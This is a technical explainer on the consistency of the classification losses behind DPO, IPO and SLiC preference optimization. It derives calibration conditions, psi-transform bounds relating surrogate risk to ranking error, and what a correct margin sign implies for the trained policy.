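# Classification-calibrated losses in preference optimization: what minimising each loss recovers

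## What are the losses, and what could it mean for one to be consistent?

Preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and training raises the model's probability of the chosen response relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) all do this without a reinforcement-learning stage. Each method computes a margin for every labelled pair, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen response, and applies a different loss function to it.

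DPO's logistic loss, SLiC's hinge loss and IPO's squared loss all come from binary classification, where statisticians minimise them in place of the error rate. They have shown that minimising some of these losses recovers only the more likely class, while minimising others also recovers its probability. Applying these results to preferences takes some care, because a language model is meant to generate text, not classify pairs, and a loss that works well for one can work badly for the other.

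### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$, $y'$ for two responses to it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the data through the preference probability

$$\eta(x,y,y') = P(\text{the annotator prefers } y \text{ to } y' \mid x, y, y').$$

Annotators disagree, so $\eta$ is usually strictly between 0 and 1, and each label is like one toss of a biased coin. If $\eta = 0.7$, about three labels in ten favour the less popular response. Swapping the two responses turns $\eta$ into $1-\eta$.

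Most datasets store only a triplet: the prompt, the preferred response, the rejected one. That is enough to define $\eta$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution $P$ of such triplets and apply Bayes' rule:

$$\eta(x,y,y') = \frac{P(x,y,y')}{P(x,y,y') + P(x,y',y)}.$$

The numerator is how often the pair appears with $y$ as the winner, and the denominator is how often it appears at all. A pair that annotators see a thousand times and a pair they see twice can have the same $\eta$.

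The Bradley-Terry model adds an assumption. It gives every response a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$\eta(x,y,y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

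The Bradley-Terry model restricts the preferences a population can have, because log-odds must add up along a chain. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 84% of the time. If the last figure is 75%, the preferences still rank the responses consistently as A, B, C, but they violate the model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues), which introduced IPO, lists the replacement of pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as one of the approximations behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older pipeline that DPO was meant to simplify.

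At least one way of collecting data makes the Bradley-Terry assumption true by construction. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a developer draws the preferred response from a "good" generator $p_+$ and, independently, the rejected response from a "bad" generator $p_-$, the resulting preference probabilities follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with reward $\log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold when humans compare two samples from one model.

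### From a reward to a policy, and back

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the distribution from which the language model draws its responses. RLHF first fits a reward to the comparisons and then looks for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

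The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ generates, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference. The solution, called the KL-regularized optimal policy, has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in a few lines in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

Fix a prompt and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

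$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. The expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right] - \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

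Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes $\pi^*$ sum to one, so it is a distribution and the expectation is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the optimum is $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, and as $\beta$ grows, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference policy.

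For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy produces the better response 20% of the time, and the better response's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the better response about 40% of the time, so the worse response is still more common.

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

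$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences of rewards. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another and $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a margin that a developer can compute from the two models' log-probabilities. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ it is

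$$u = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Each of the two terms is the implicit reward of a response. DPO treats $\sigma(u)$ as the model's predicted probability of the label and minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(u)$ over the dataset. This is logistic regression with an unusual formula for the score.

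Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards this way does not rule any out, as long as the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. They group together all rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt. Rewards in one group imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, and each group contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof lets $\pi$ be any distribution, but a network with finitely many weights cannot represent every distribution exactly.

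### The family of losses

The logistic function enters this derivation only at the last step. The margin comes from the KL-regularized objective, and a developer could apply another function to it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generalises the method by taking any suitable loss $\varphi$ from binary classification and choosing the policy that minimises the average of $\varphi(u)$ over labelled pairs. The paper matches three classical losses to existing methods and lists three more that had no counterpart in preference optimization. The table adds the value of each loss at a badly wrong margin, at zero, and at a comfortably right one.

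| Classification loss | $\varphi(u)$ | Value at $u=-3,\ 0,\ 3$ | Convex | Preference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 3.05, 0.69, 0.05 | yes | DPO |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | 4, 1, 0 | yes | SLiC |
| Squared | $(u-1)^2$ | 16, 1, 4 | yes | IPO |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 20.1, 1, 0.05 | yes | none |
| Truncated squared | $(\max(0,\,1-u))^2$ | 16, 1, 0 | yes | none |
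| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.91, 0.25, 0.002 | no | none |

Only the squared loss rises at large positive margins. Its minimum is at a margin of 1, so a pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of more than 2 has a higher loss than a pair with a margin of zero. The hinge and truncated squared losses are flat from 1 onwards, and the other three keep falling, but more and more slowly.

The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues present all six losses as convex. Its value always lies between 0 and 1, and a convex function bounded on the whole real line must be constant. Savage is concave below $u = -\log 2$, about $-0.69$, where it starts to level off, so a pair that the model gets very wrong adds hardly more loss than one it gets moderately wrong. This limits the influence of outliers. However, theorems that assume convexity do not apply to Savage, so results about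 it need a separate argument.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the IPO loss in its usual form, $(\rho - 1/(2\tau))^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$ and $\tau$ is IPO's own regularization constant. Since $(\beta\rho-1)^2 = \beta^2(\rho - 1/\beta)^2$, this is the same as the table's IPO loss with $\beta = 2\tau$, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the minimiser.

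SLiC differs from its table entry by more than notation. In the form that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained on human feedback, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

The margin here compares the model's own probabilities of the two responses, without a reference policy. A positive margin therefore means that the model is more likely to produce $y_w$ than $y_l$, whereas a positive DPO margin means only that the balance has shifted towards $y_w$ relative to the reference. The last term is a supervised term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to a target response $y_{\text{ref}}$. Like the KL penalty elsewhere, it keeps the model near its starting point. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this term out of their analysis.

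Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced the hinge loss on a reference-normalised margin in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They built it as the support-vector-machine counterpart of DPO, and called SLiC "almost" equivalent to a support vector machine. They also dropped the supervised term because it did not significantly improve their final metrics. This is some evidence that the simplified loss is close to SLiC in practice, at least for the T5 models they trained, but theory about the hinge row strictly applies only to the simplified loss.

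### Why minimise a surrogate at all?

If the aim is to agree with annotators, the natural quantity to minimise is the ranking error, the probability that the sign of the margin disagrees with the label. Wills and colleagues use its complement, which they call contextual preference accuracy, and give half credit for a margin of exactly zero. Even a perfect model has some ranking error, because on a pair with $\eta = 0.7$, for example, neither sign agrees with more than 70% of the labels. The best achievable accuracy is the average of $\max(\eta, 1-\eta)$ over pairs.

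Accuracies well short of 100% are therefore hard to interpret. The 11-billion-parameter ranking model that Liu and colleagues trained matched 73.23% of held-out human labels on a summarization task and 69.75% on an assistant task. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among annotators and some may come from model error, but the figures alone are not enough to determine how much is due to each.

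Ranking error is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it is a step function of the margin, equal to 1 when the margin is negative and 0 when it is positive. A slight change to a network's weights changes the sign of the margin for almost no pairs, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for an update. The error is also the same for a margin of $-0.01$ as for a margin of $-10$, although a small update would correct the first.

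A surrogate loss replaces the step with a function that slopes. All six losses in the table slope downwards at zero, so the gradient pushes the optimiser to raise the margin of an undecided pair. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), the standard reference on the subject, describes the trade-off: convexity makes the computation efficient, but the substitution has statistical consequences. The computational benefit is weaker for language models than it was for support vector machines. A loss that is convex in the margin is still far from convex in the weights of a neural network, so the surrogate mainly provides a usable gradient. The statistical concern is unchanged, because the developer still minimises the surrogate in the hope of making the step loss small, and someone has to check that the first achieves the second.

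### Three things a loss could recover

Take a single pair with preference probability $\eta$, and let $u$ be the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$. With probability $\eta$ the annotator prefers $y$ and the loss is $\varphi(u)$; otherwise the roles swap and the loss is $\varphi(-u)$. The expected loss on the pair is

$$\eta\,\varphi(u) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-u).$$

Let $u^*(\eta)$ be the margin that minimises it. "Consistent" can mean at least three things about $u^*$, and papers on preference optimization do not always specify which.

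**Sign consistency** requires $u^*(\eta)$ to have the same sign as $2\eta - 1$ whenever $\eta \neq 1/2$, with no constraint on the size of the margin. A minimiser that meets this condition ranks each pair as the majority of annotators do, so it has the lowest possible ranking error. The classification literature calls a loss with this property classification-calibrated, and a short theorem characterises the convex losses that have it.

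**Probability consistency** also depends on the size of $u^*(\eta)$. A link function, fixed before seeing the data, must turn $u^*(\eta)$ back into $\eta$ for every $\eta$. A loss that has such a link is called a proper composite loss. When the link is the logistic sigmoid, the recovered number is the Bradley-Terry probability in its usual form, but other links are legitimate. For example, a margin of 0.4 under the link $(1+u)/2$ and a margin of about 0.85 under the sigmoid both give $\eta = 0.7$.

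**Policy consistency** concerns what the model generates. A loss is policy consistent if, whenever the preferences follow Bradley-Terry with reward $r$, the policy that minimises the loss equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, where $\beta$ is the same as in the margin.

Each requirement implies the one before it. If the policy is right, then $u$ is the true difference of rewards and $\sigma(u) = \eta$; if the probability is right, it falls on the right side of one half. The reverse implications fail, as the pair with $\eta = 0.7$ shows. With $\beta = 1$, the KL-regularized optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of $y$ against $y'$ by $7/3$, or about 2.3. A margin of 0.4 multiplies them by 1.5, and a margin of 5 by 148. All three policies have the right sign, and the margin of 0.4 also encodes the right probability under its own link, but the policies would generate quite different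 text.

How much a developer needs the loss to recover depends on the use. Picking the better of two drafts requires only the correct sign of the margin. Telling whether a preference is near-unanimous or contested requires the probability. If the developer samples from the trained model, the size of every margin matters.

The definition of policy consistency has to name the reward, because any policy that keeps the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is KL-regularized optimal for its own implicit reward. Tang and colleagues prove that for every loss in their family, the minimising policy is the KL-regularized optimal policy for a reward that minimises the same loss. This result is closer to a change of variables than to a proof that all six losses are policy consistent, since what matters is which reward each loss picks out. A designer might also want a reward other than the Bradley-Terry reward.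 IPO aims at a policy built on the preference probabilities themselves, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt at DPO's target.

### Which minimiser?

All three definitions refer to an ideal minimiser, which is fitted to the whole population of comparisons and can take any margin on each pair. A trained model falls short of this ideal in several ways, three of which Wills and colleagues distinguish. First, the margin has to be a difference of two scores, so if the preferences do not fit that form, no amount of capacity will help. Second, the network can represent only some scores. Third, the dataset is finite.

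Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the population logistic loss over all score functions recovers the exact $\eta$ when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and otherwise finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in average KL divergence. The theorem does not cover a finite dataset with one label per pair and a model flexible enough to fit every label. There, the observed frequency on each pair is 1 or 0, so the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, and minimising it drives them to infinity whether the true $\eta$ is 0.55 or 0.95.

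Even unlimited labels may not be enough, because they may all fall on the same pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three responses, of which annotators only ever compare two. Minimising the population IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the third, so a policy can minimise the loss exactly while putting nearly all its probability on the third response. Some of these minimisers have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy. The same problem affects every loss in the table, since a function of margins constrains only the responses that appear in some comparison. Any claim of policy consistency therefore needs an assumption about which pairs the data cover, as well as any assumptions about the loss.

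## When does minimising a surrogate give the right sign for each pair?

The easiest setting for a loss has unlimited labels on every pair and no restriction on the margin. Let the margin be any function $f(x,y,y')$ of the prompt and the two responses, and not necessarily a difference of two scores. The margin on one pair then puts no constraint on the margin on any other, so minimising the average loss over the population amounts to minimising the expected loss on each pair separately. The classification literature calls that expected loss the conditional risk:

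$$C_\eta(u) = \eta\,\varphi(u) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-u).$$

If minimising a loss gives the wrong sign even when each pair's margin can be chosen freely, neither more data nor a larger network will fix it. A loss that passes this test may still fail when the margin has to be a difference of scores.

### Classification calibration

Two numbers describe how a loss treats a pair with preference probability $\eta$. The first, $H(\eta)$, is the lowest conditional risk that any margin can achieve. The second, $H^-(\eta)$, is the lowest that a margin can achieve if it is zero or has the wrong sign, that is, if $u(2\eta-1) \le 0$. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if

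$$H^-(\eta) > H(\eta) \quad \text{for every } \eta \neq \tfrac12.$$

Forcing the wrong answer always raises the lowest achievable expected loss, so a minimising margin, if one exists, must have the sign of $2\eta - 1$. The condition requires nothing at $\eta = 1/2$, where neither sign is better. It is a pointwise version of Fisher consistency, for which Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2004 note by Lin.

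The definition compares two infima because some losses have no minimiser. For example, the sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(u)$ has conditional risk $1-(2\eta-1)\tanh(u)$. At $\eta = 0.7$, this risk falls towards 0.6 as the margin grows without reaching it, so no margin minimises it. But every zero or negative margin gives a risk of at least 1, so the loss is calibrated.

### A test at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex $\varphi$ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and $\varphi'(0) < 0$, so checking a convex loss does not require working out $H$ and $H^-$ for every $\eta$. The proof uses little more than the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents.

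Start with a convex loss that has a negative derivative at zero, and take a pair with $\eta > 1/2$. The slope of the conditional risk at zero is

$$C_\eta'(0) = \eta\,\varphi'(0) - (1-\eta)\,\varphi'(0) = (2\eta-1)\,\varphi'(0) < 0.$$

A small step to the right of zero therefore lowers the risk. A step to the left can't lower it. $C_\eta$ is convex because it is a weighted sum of convex functions, so it never falls below its tangent at zero, and to the left of zero that tangent is higher than $C_\eta(0)$. The lowest risk at a zero or negative margin is thus $C_\eta(0) = \varphi(0)$, which is strictly higher than the risk at some positive margin. For $\eta < 1/2$ the same argument applies with left and right exchanged.

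For the converse, suppose the loss has a kink at zero, with slope $a$ on the left and a larger slope $b$ on the right. Convexity gives $\varphi(u) \ge \varphi(0) + bu$ and $\varphi(-u) \ge \varphi(0) - au$ for every $u > 0$, and so

$$C_\eta(u) \ge \varphi(0) + \big[\eta b - (1-\eta)a\big]u.$$

At $\eta = 1/2$ the bracket equals $(b-a)/2 > 0$, and it stays positive when $\eta$ is slightly above one half. For those values of $\eta$ no positive margin does better than a margin of zero, so the loss is not calibrated. In the remaining case, the loss is differentiable at zero with $\varphi'(0) \ge 0$. Then $a = b = \varphi'(0)$ and the bracket becomes $(2\eta-1)\varphi'(0) \ge 0$, so again no positive margin does better than a margin of zero.

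A kink at zero can stop even a strictly convex, decreasing loss from giving the right sign. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2u}$ for $u \le 0$ and $e^{-u}$ for $u > 0$, whose slope jumps from $-2$ to $-1$ at zero. Putting those slopes into the bracket gives $2 - 3\eta$, so the best margin is zero for any $\eta$ between one half and two thirds. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer one response, minimising this loss still gives both responses the same score.

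The same problem would arise in SLiC if the constant $\delta$ in its loss were zero. The hinge would become $\max(0,-u)$, with its kink at zero, and the conditional risk would be $(1-\eta)u$ for $u > 0$ and $-\eta u$ for $u < 0$. This risk is minimised at $u = 0$ for every $\eta$ strictly between 0 and 1, so a model that ranked neither response above the other in any pair would be optimal. A positive $\delta$ moves the kink away from zero and restores calibration.

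All the convex losses from the previous section pass the test. The table gives their slopes at zero and the margins that minimise the conditional risk when $0<\eta<1$.

| Loss | Slope at zero | Minimising margin | Value at $\eta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $-1/2$ | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.85 |
| Hinge | $-1$ | sign of $2\eta-1$ | 1 |
| Squared | $-2$ | $2\eta-1$ | 0.4 |
| Exponential | $-1$ | $\frac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.42 |
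| Truncated squared | $-2$ | $2\eta-1$ | 0.4 |
| Savage | $-1/4$ | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.85 |

The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, but a kink there does not stop it from meeting the theorem's condition. The squared loss also meets the condition, even though it increases beyond a margin of 1, because the theorem does not require the loss to decrease everywhere.

### Savage

A negative slope at zero is not enough for a loss that isn't convex, because the loss might dip lower somewhere on the wrong side. The Savage loss needs its own check, which turns out to be short. Write $p = \sigma(u)$. Then $1/(1+e^u) = 1-p$, so $\varphi(u) = (1-p)^2$ and $\varphi(-u) = p^2$. The conditional risk is

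$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = (p-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta).$$

The expected loss is minimised at $p = \eta$, which means $u = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and this margin has the right sign. If the margin is zero or has the wrong sign, $p$ is either $1/2$ or on the opposite side of $1/2$ from $\eta$. The smallest excess expected loss is then $(\eta - \tfrac12)^2$, which is positive unless $\eta = 1/2$, so the Savage loss is calibrated.

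A more general argument covers many other non-convex losses. Course notes by Xinhai Zhang and Wenshu Dai, *Convex Relexation of ERM*, give a theorem that assumes only that $\varphi(u) < \varphi(-u)$ for every positive $u$ and that $\varphi'(0)$ exists and is not zero. Suppose $\bar u$ minimises the conditional risk. It must do at least as well as its mirror image $-\bar u$, so

$$C_\eta(\bar u) - C_\eta(-\bar u) = (2\eta-1)\big[\varphi(\bar u) - \varphi(-\bar u)\big] \le 0.$$

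If $\eta > 1/2$, this rules out a negative $\bar u$, and the nonzero derivative rules out $\bar u = 0$. The theorem assumes that a minimiser exists, so it does not apply to the sigmoid loss.

### From excess risk to ranking error

Calibration describes an exact minimiser, which training never produces. A developer would want to know whether a loss close to its minimum implies a ranking error close to its minimum. Zhang's (2004) *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* studies classifiers that minimise a convex upper bound on the error. It bounds the gap between their error rate and the best possible one by a constant times a power of the excess surrogate risk. The bound by Bartlett and colleagues needs weaker conditions than Zhang's and is the best of its kind. Steinwart's (2005) *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized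 Kernel Classifiers* proves that several kinds of support vector machine reach the best error rate in the limit on every classification problem. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's (2014) *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* lists a 2007 paper by Steinwart among the other main results on surrogate consistency.

The derivation starts with how much a single mistake adds to the ranking error. On a pair with $\eta = 0.7$, the right sign disagrees with 30% of labels and the wrong sign with 70%, so a mistake adds 0.4. In general, it adds $\theta = |2\eta-1|$. The excess ranking error is the average over all pairs, counting $\theta$ for each pair the model gets wrong and zero for the rest.

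The same mistake also has a price in surrogate risk, which is at least $H^-(\eta) - H(\eta)$ by the definition of $H^-$. Swapping the two responses leaves this difference unchanged, so it depends on $\eta$ only through $\theta$. Call it $\psi(\theta)$. For a convex calibrated loss the proof above showed that $H^-(\eta) = \varphi(0)$, and therefore

$$\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - H\!\left(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

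This is the $\psi$-transform of the loss. $H$ is the lowest of a family of straight lines in $\eta$, one for each margin, which makes it concave and makes $\psi$ convex. Also $\psi(0) = 0$. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is no greater than the average of the function, so

$$\psi(\text{excess ranking error}) \;\le\; \text{average of } \psi(\theta) \text{ over mistakes} \;\le\; \text{excess surrogate risk},$$

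where pairs with the right sign again count as zero in the average. For some non-convex losses $H^- - H$ is not convex in $\theta$, and the largest convex function below it has to take its place. Savage does not need this correction.

Computing the transform requires only $H$. Between margins of $-1$ and $1$, the conditional hinge risk is the straight line $1-(2\eta-1)u$. Its minimum is $1-\theta$, so the transform is $\varphi(0)-(1-\theta)=\theta$, since $\varphi(0)=1$. The conditional squared risk is $1-2(2\eta-1)u+u^2$, with minimum $1-\theta^2$, so the transform is $\theta^2$. The truncated squared loss has the same transform because the best margin lies between $-1$ and $1$, where the two losses agree. For the exponential loss, $H(\eta)=2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}=\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, so the transform is $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$.

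For the logistic loss, $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\eta$, and $\varphi(0) = \log 2$ is the entropy of a fair coin. The difference $\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - H(\eta)$ is the KL divergence of the first coin from the fair one. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a KL divergence from below by a squared difference of probabilities, gives $\psi(\theta) \ge 2(\eta-\tfrac12)^2 = \theta^2/2$.

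| Loss | $\psi(\theta)$ | Bound on excess ranking error when excess surrogate risk is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\theta$ | 0.02 |
| Squared, truncated squared | $\theta^2$ | 0.14 |
| Exponential | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.20 |
| Logistic | at least $\theta^2/2$ | 0.20 |
| Savage | $\theta^2/4$ | 0.28 |

*Large margin classifiers*, an earlier conference paper by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, tabulates a larger transform for the logistic loss, which equals 1 at $\theta = 1$. The correct value there is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a bound based on that table would be too optimistic.

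The last column comes from inverting $\psi$. With the squared loss, the excess ranking error is at most the square root of the excess risk, so an excess risk of 0.02 allows an excess ranking error of up to about 0.14. The error can be this large if annotators split 57 to 43 on every pair in the population, so that $\theta$ is about 0.14, and the model gives every pair a margin just on the wrong side of zero. The model then gets every pair wrong, although its excess squared risk is only about 0.02. Bartlett and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every loss, so improving the bound requires assumptions about the data.

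### Why the bounds do not rank the losses

The same excess risk of 0.02 means different things for different losses, because the bound depends on how each loss is scaled. The table therefore doesn't show that the hinge loss is ten times better than the logistic loss. For example, multiplying the Savage loss by 4, so that it equals 1 at zero like the hinge loss, leaves the minimising margins unchanged but changes the transform to $\theta^2$. An excess risk of 0.02 on the new scale then gives a bound of 0.14 instead of 0.28.

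Rescaling cannot turn $\theta^2$ into $\theta$, so the hinge loss still has the better-shaped bound. However, its excess risk can be large even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose every pair has $\eta = 0.7$ and a model gives each one a margin of 0.1. The model makes no avoidable mistakes. Its excess squared risk is $(0.1-0.4)^2 = 0.09$, but its excess hinge risk is $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, because the hinge risk is minimised only at a margin of 1. Ranking the losses would require knowing how small an excess risk each reaches with the same model and data, which cannot be determined from the $\psi$-transform.

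Bartlett and colleagues give a partial answer for finite samples. A flatter loss has a better transform, but the excess surrogate risk falls faster with the number of examples $n$ when the loss is more strongly curved. If the candidate functions form a convex set, the excess surrogate risk relative to the best candidate can shrink roughly as $1/n$ for a loss with quadratic curvature, and the rate slows towards $1/\sqrt n$ as the loss gets flatter. They simulated this with up to 10,000 examples and a family of losses built from $|u|^p - 2u$. The excess risk fell roughly as $1/n$ for $p = 1.5$ and $p = 2$, and was compatible with the predicted $n^{-0.7}$ for $p = 3.5$. These rates do not apply directly to a language model, because the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent do not generally form a convex set.

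### Fewer close calls, better rates

The worst case for the squared loss consisted entirely of near-ties. If near-ties are rare, a given excess surrogate risk allows fewer mistakes, because a mistake on a clear-cut pair adds a lot to that risk.

The simplest version assumes that no pair has a preference split closer than 70 to 30, so that $\theta \ge 0.4$ everywhere. A mistake then raises the expected squared loss by at least $\theta^2 \ge 0.4\,\theta$. Averaging over mistakes, the excess ranking error is at most $1/0.4 = 2.5$ times the excess squared risk. An excess risk of 0.02 therefore gives a bound of 0.05 instead of 0.14. For the logistic loss, the same assumption lowers the bound from 0.20 to about 0.10. The hinge bound stays at 0.02 because it was already proportional to the excess risk.

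Real data will usually contain some near-ties, and a condition that Mammen and Tsybakov introduced in 1999 allows for them. It requires that for some constants $c$ and $\kappa$,

$$P\big(0 < |\eta - \tfrac12| \le \varepsilon\big) \le c\,\varepsilon^{\kappa} \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

A larger $\kappa$ means fewer close calls. Exact ties do not count, since no model can get them wrong. Bartlett and colleagues split the pairs at a threshold. Mistakes below it are rare and each adds little to the ranking error, while mistakes above it are expensive in surrogate risk. Choosing the threshold to balance the two groups gives, for a loss with a quadratic transform, a bound of the form

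$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \text{constant} \times (\text{excess surrogate risk})^{1/(2-\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}.$$

With no assumption about noise, $\alpha = 0$ and the exponent is one half, as before. If the values of $\eta$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\kappa = 1$ and the exponent is two thirds. The exponent approaches 1 as near-ties disappear. In that case, if the excess surrogate risk falls as $1/n$, the bound on ranking error improves from $1/\sqrt n$ to nearly $1/n$. The developer doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or change the loss to get this tighter bound.

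Preference data may be an unfavourable case, because many pairs could be close to even when both responses come from the same model. The square-root bound is then the relevant one.

### From classification to preferences

These results apply to preferences if we treat the triple $(x,y,y')$ as the object to classify and the annotator's choice as its label. Tang and colleagues do this in an appendix to their paper on the general family of losses. They state the consistency theorem for convex, continuously differentiable losses with a negative slope at zero, and conclude that every loss in their table recovers the sign of the preference when the model is a general function of both responses. The theorem as they state it doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a kink, or Savage, which is not convex. Their conclusion still holds for the hinge loss by the test at zero, and for Savage by the direct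 check.

These results assume that the margin can be a general function of both responses. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60 to 40. An unrestricted margin can be positive on all three comparisons and so match the majority every time, but a difference of scores cannot. The unrestricted model also needs no extra rule to stay consistent when the responses are swapped. Swapping them replaces $\eta$ with $1-\eta$, and since $C_{1-\eta}(-u) = C_\eta(u)$, the minimising margin changes sign. DPO, IPO and SLiC all use score differences. For such pointwise models, Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of the results carry over in practice, for example when the Bradley-Terry model is approximately right.

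Wills and colleagues work out the logistic case in terms of contextual preference accuracy, the complement of the ranking error. The minimiser of the logistic loss is the log-odds $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which has the sign of $2\eta-1$, so it attains the best possible accuracy. For any other margin function they prove

$$\text{accuracy lost} \le \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\text{excess logistic risk}}.$$

Wills and colleagues present this bound as a standard result in a new setting. It also follows from $\psi(\theta) \ge \theta^2/2$, but their proof is more direct. Let $q = \sigma(u)$ be the model's predicted preference probability on a pair. If the margin has the wrong sign, $\tfrac12$ lies between $\eta$ and $q$, so the accuracy lost, $2|\eta-\tfrac12|$, is at most $2|\eta-q|$. A tie loses half as much and satisfies the same inequality. The excess logistic risk on the pair is the KL divergence between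 Bernoulli distributions with means $\eta$ and $q$, and Pinsker's inequality bounds $|\eta-q|$ by the square root of half that divergence. The accuracy lost on each pair is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of its excess risk, and Jensen's inequality extends the bound to the average.

The bound is weak as a practical guarantee. To ensure that accuracy is within one percentage point of the best achievable, the excess logistic risk would have to be at most 0.00005. Before DPO's first update, the policy equals the reference and every margin is zero. If all pairs have $\eta = 0.7$, the excess risk is then about 0.08, and the bound allows accuracy to be up to 0.41 below the best achievable, whereas the actual gap is 0.2. A developer also can't read the excess risk off a training curve, because the curve shows only the loss. The lowest achievable loss depends on how much annotators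 disagree, which can't be determined from one label per pair. The bound is mostly useful for showing that, with an unrestricted margin, accuracy must approach its optimum as logistic risk approaches its minimum.

### What a correct sign means for the policy

With DPO's margin, the policy's odds of $y$ against $y'$ are $e^{u/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. As Wills and colleagues point out, a correct sign therefore means that training has raised the preferred response's relative odds, but the policy may still be more likely to produce the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response probability 1% and the rejected one 10%, and training changes these to 2% and 8%. The odds have risen from 0.1 to 0.25, so the margin is positive and the pair counts as correct, but the policy is still four times as likely to produce the rejected response.

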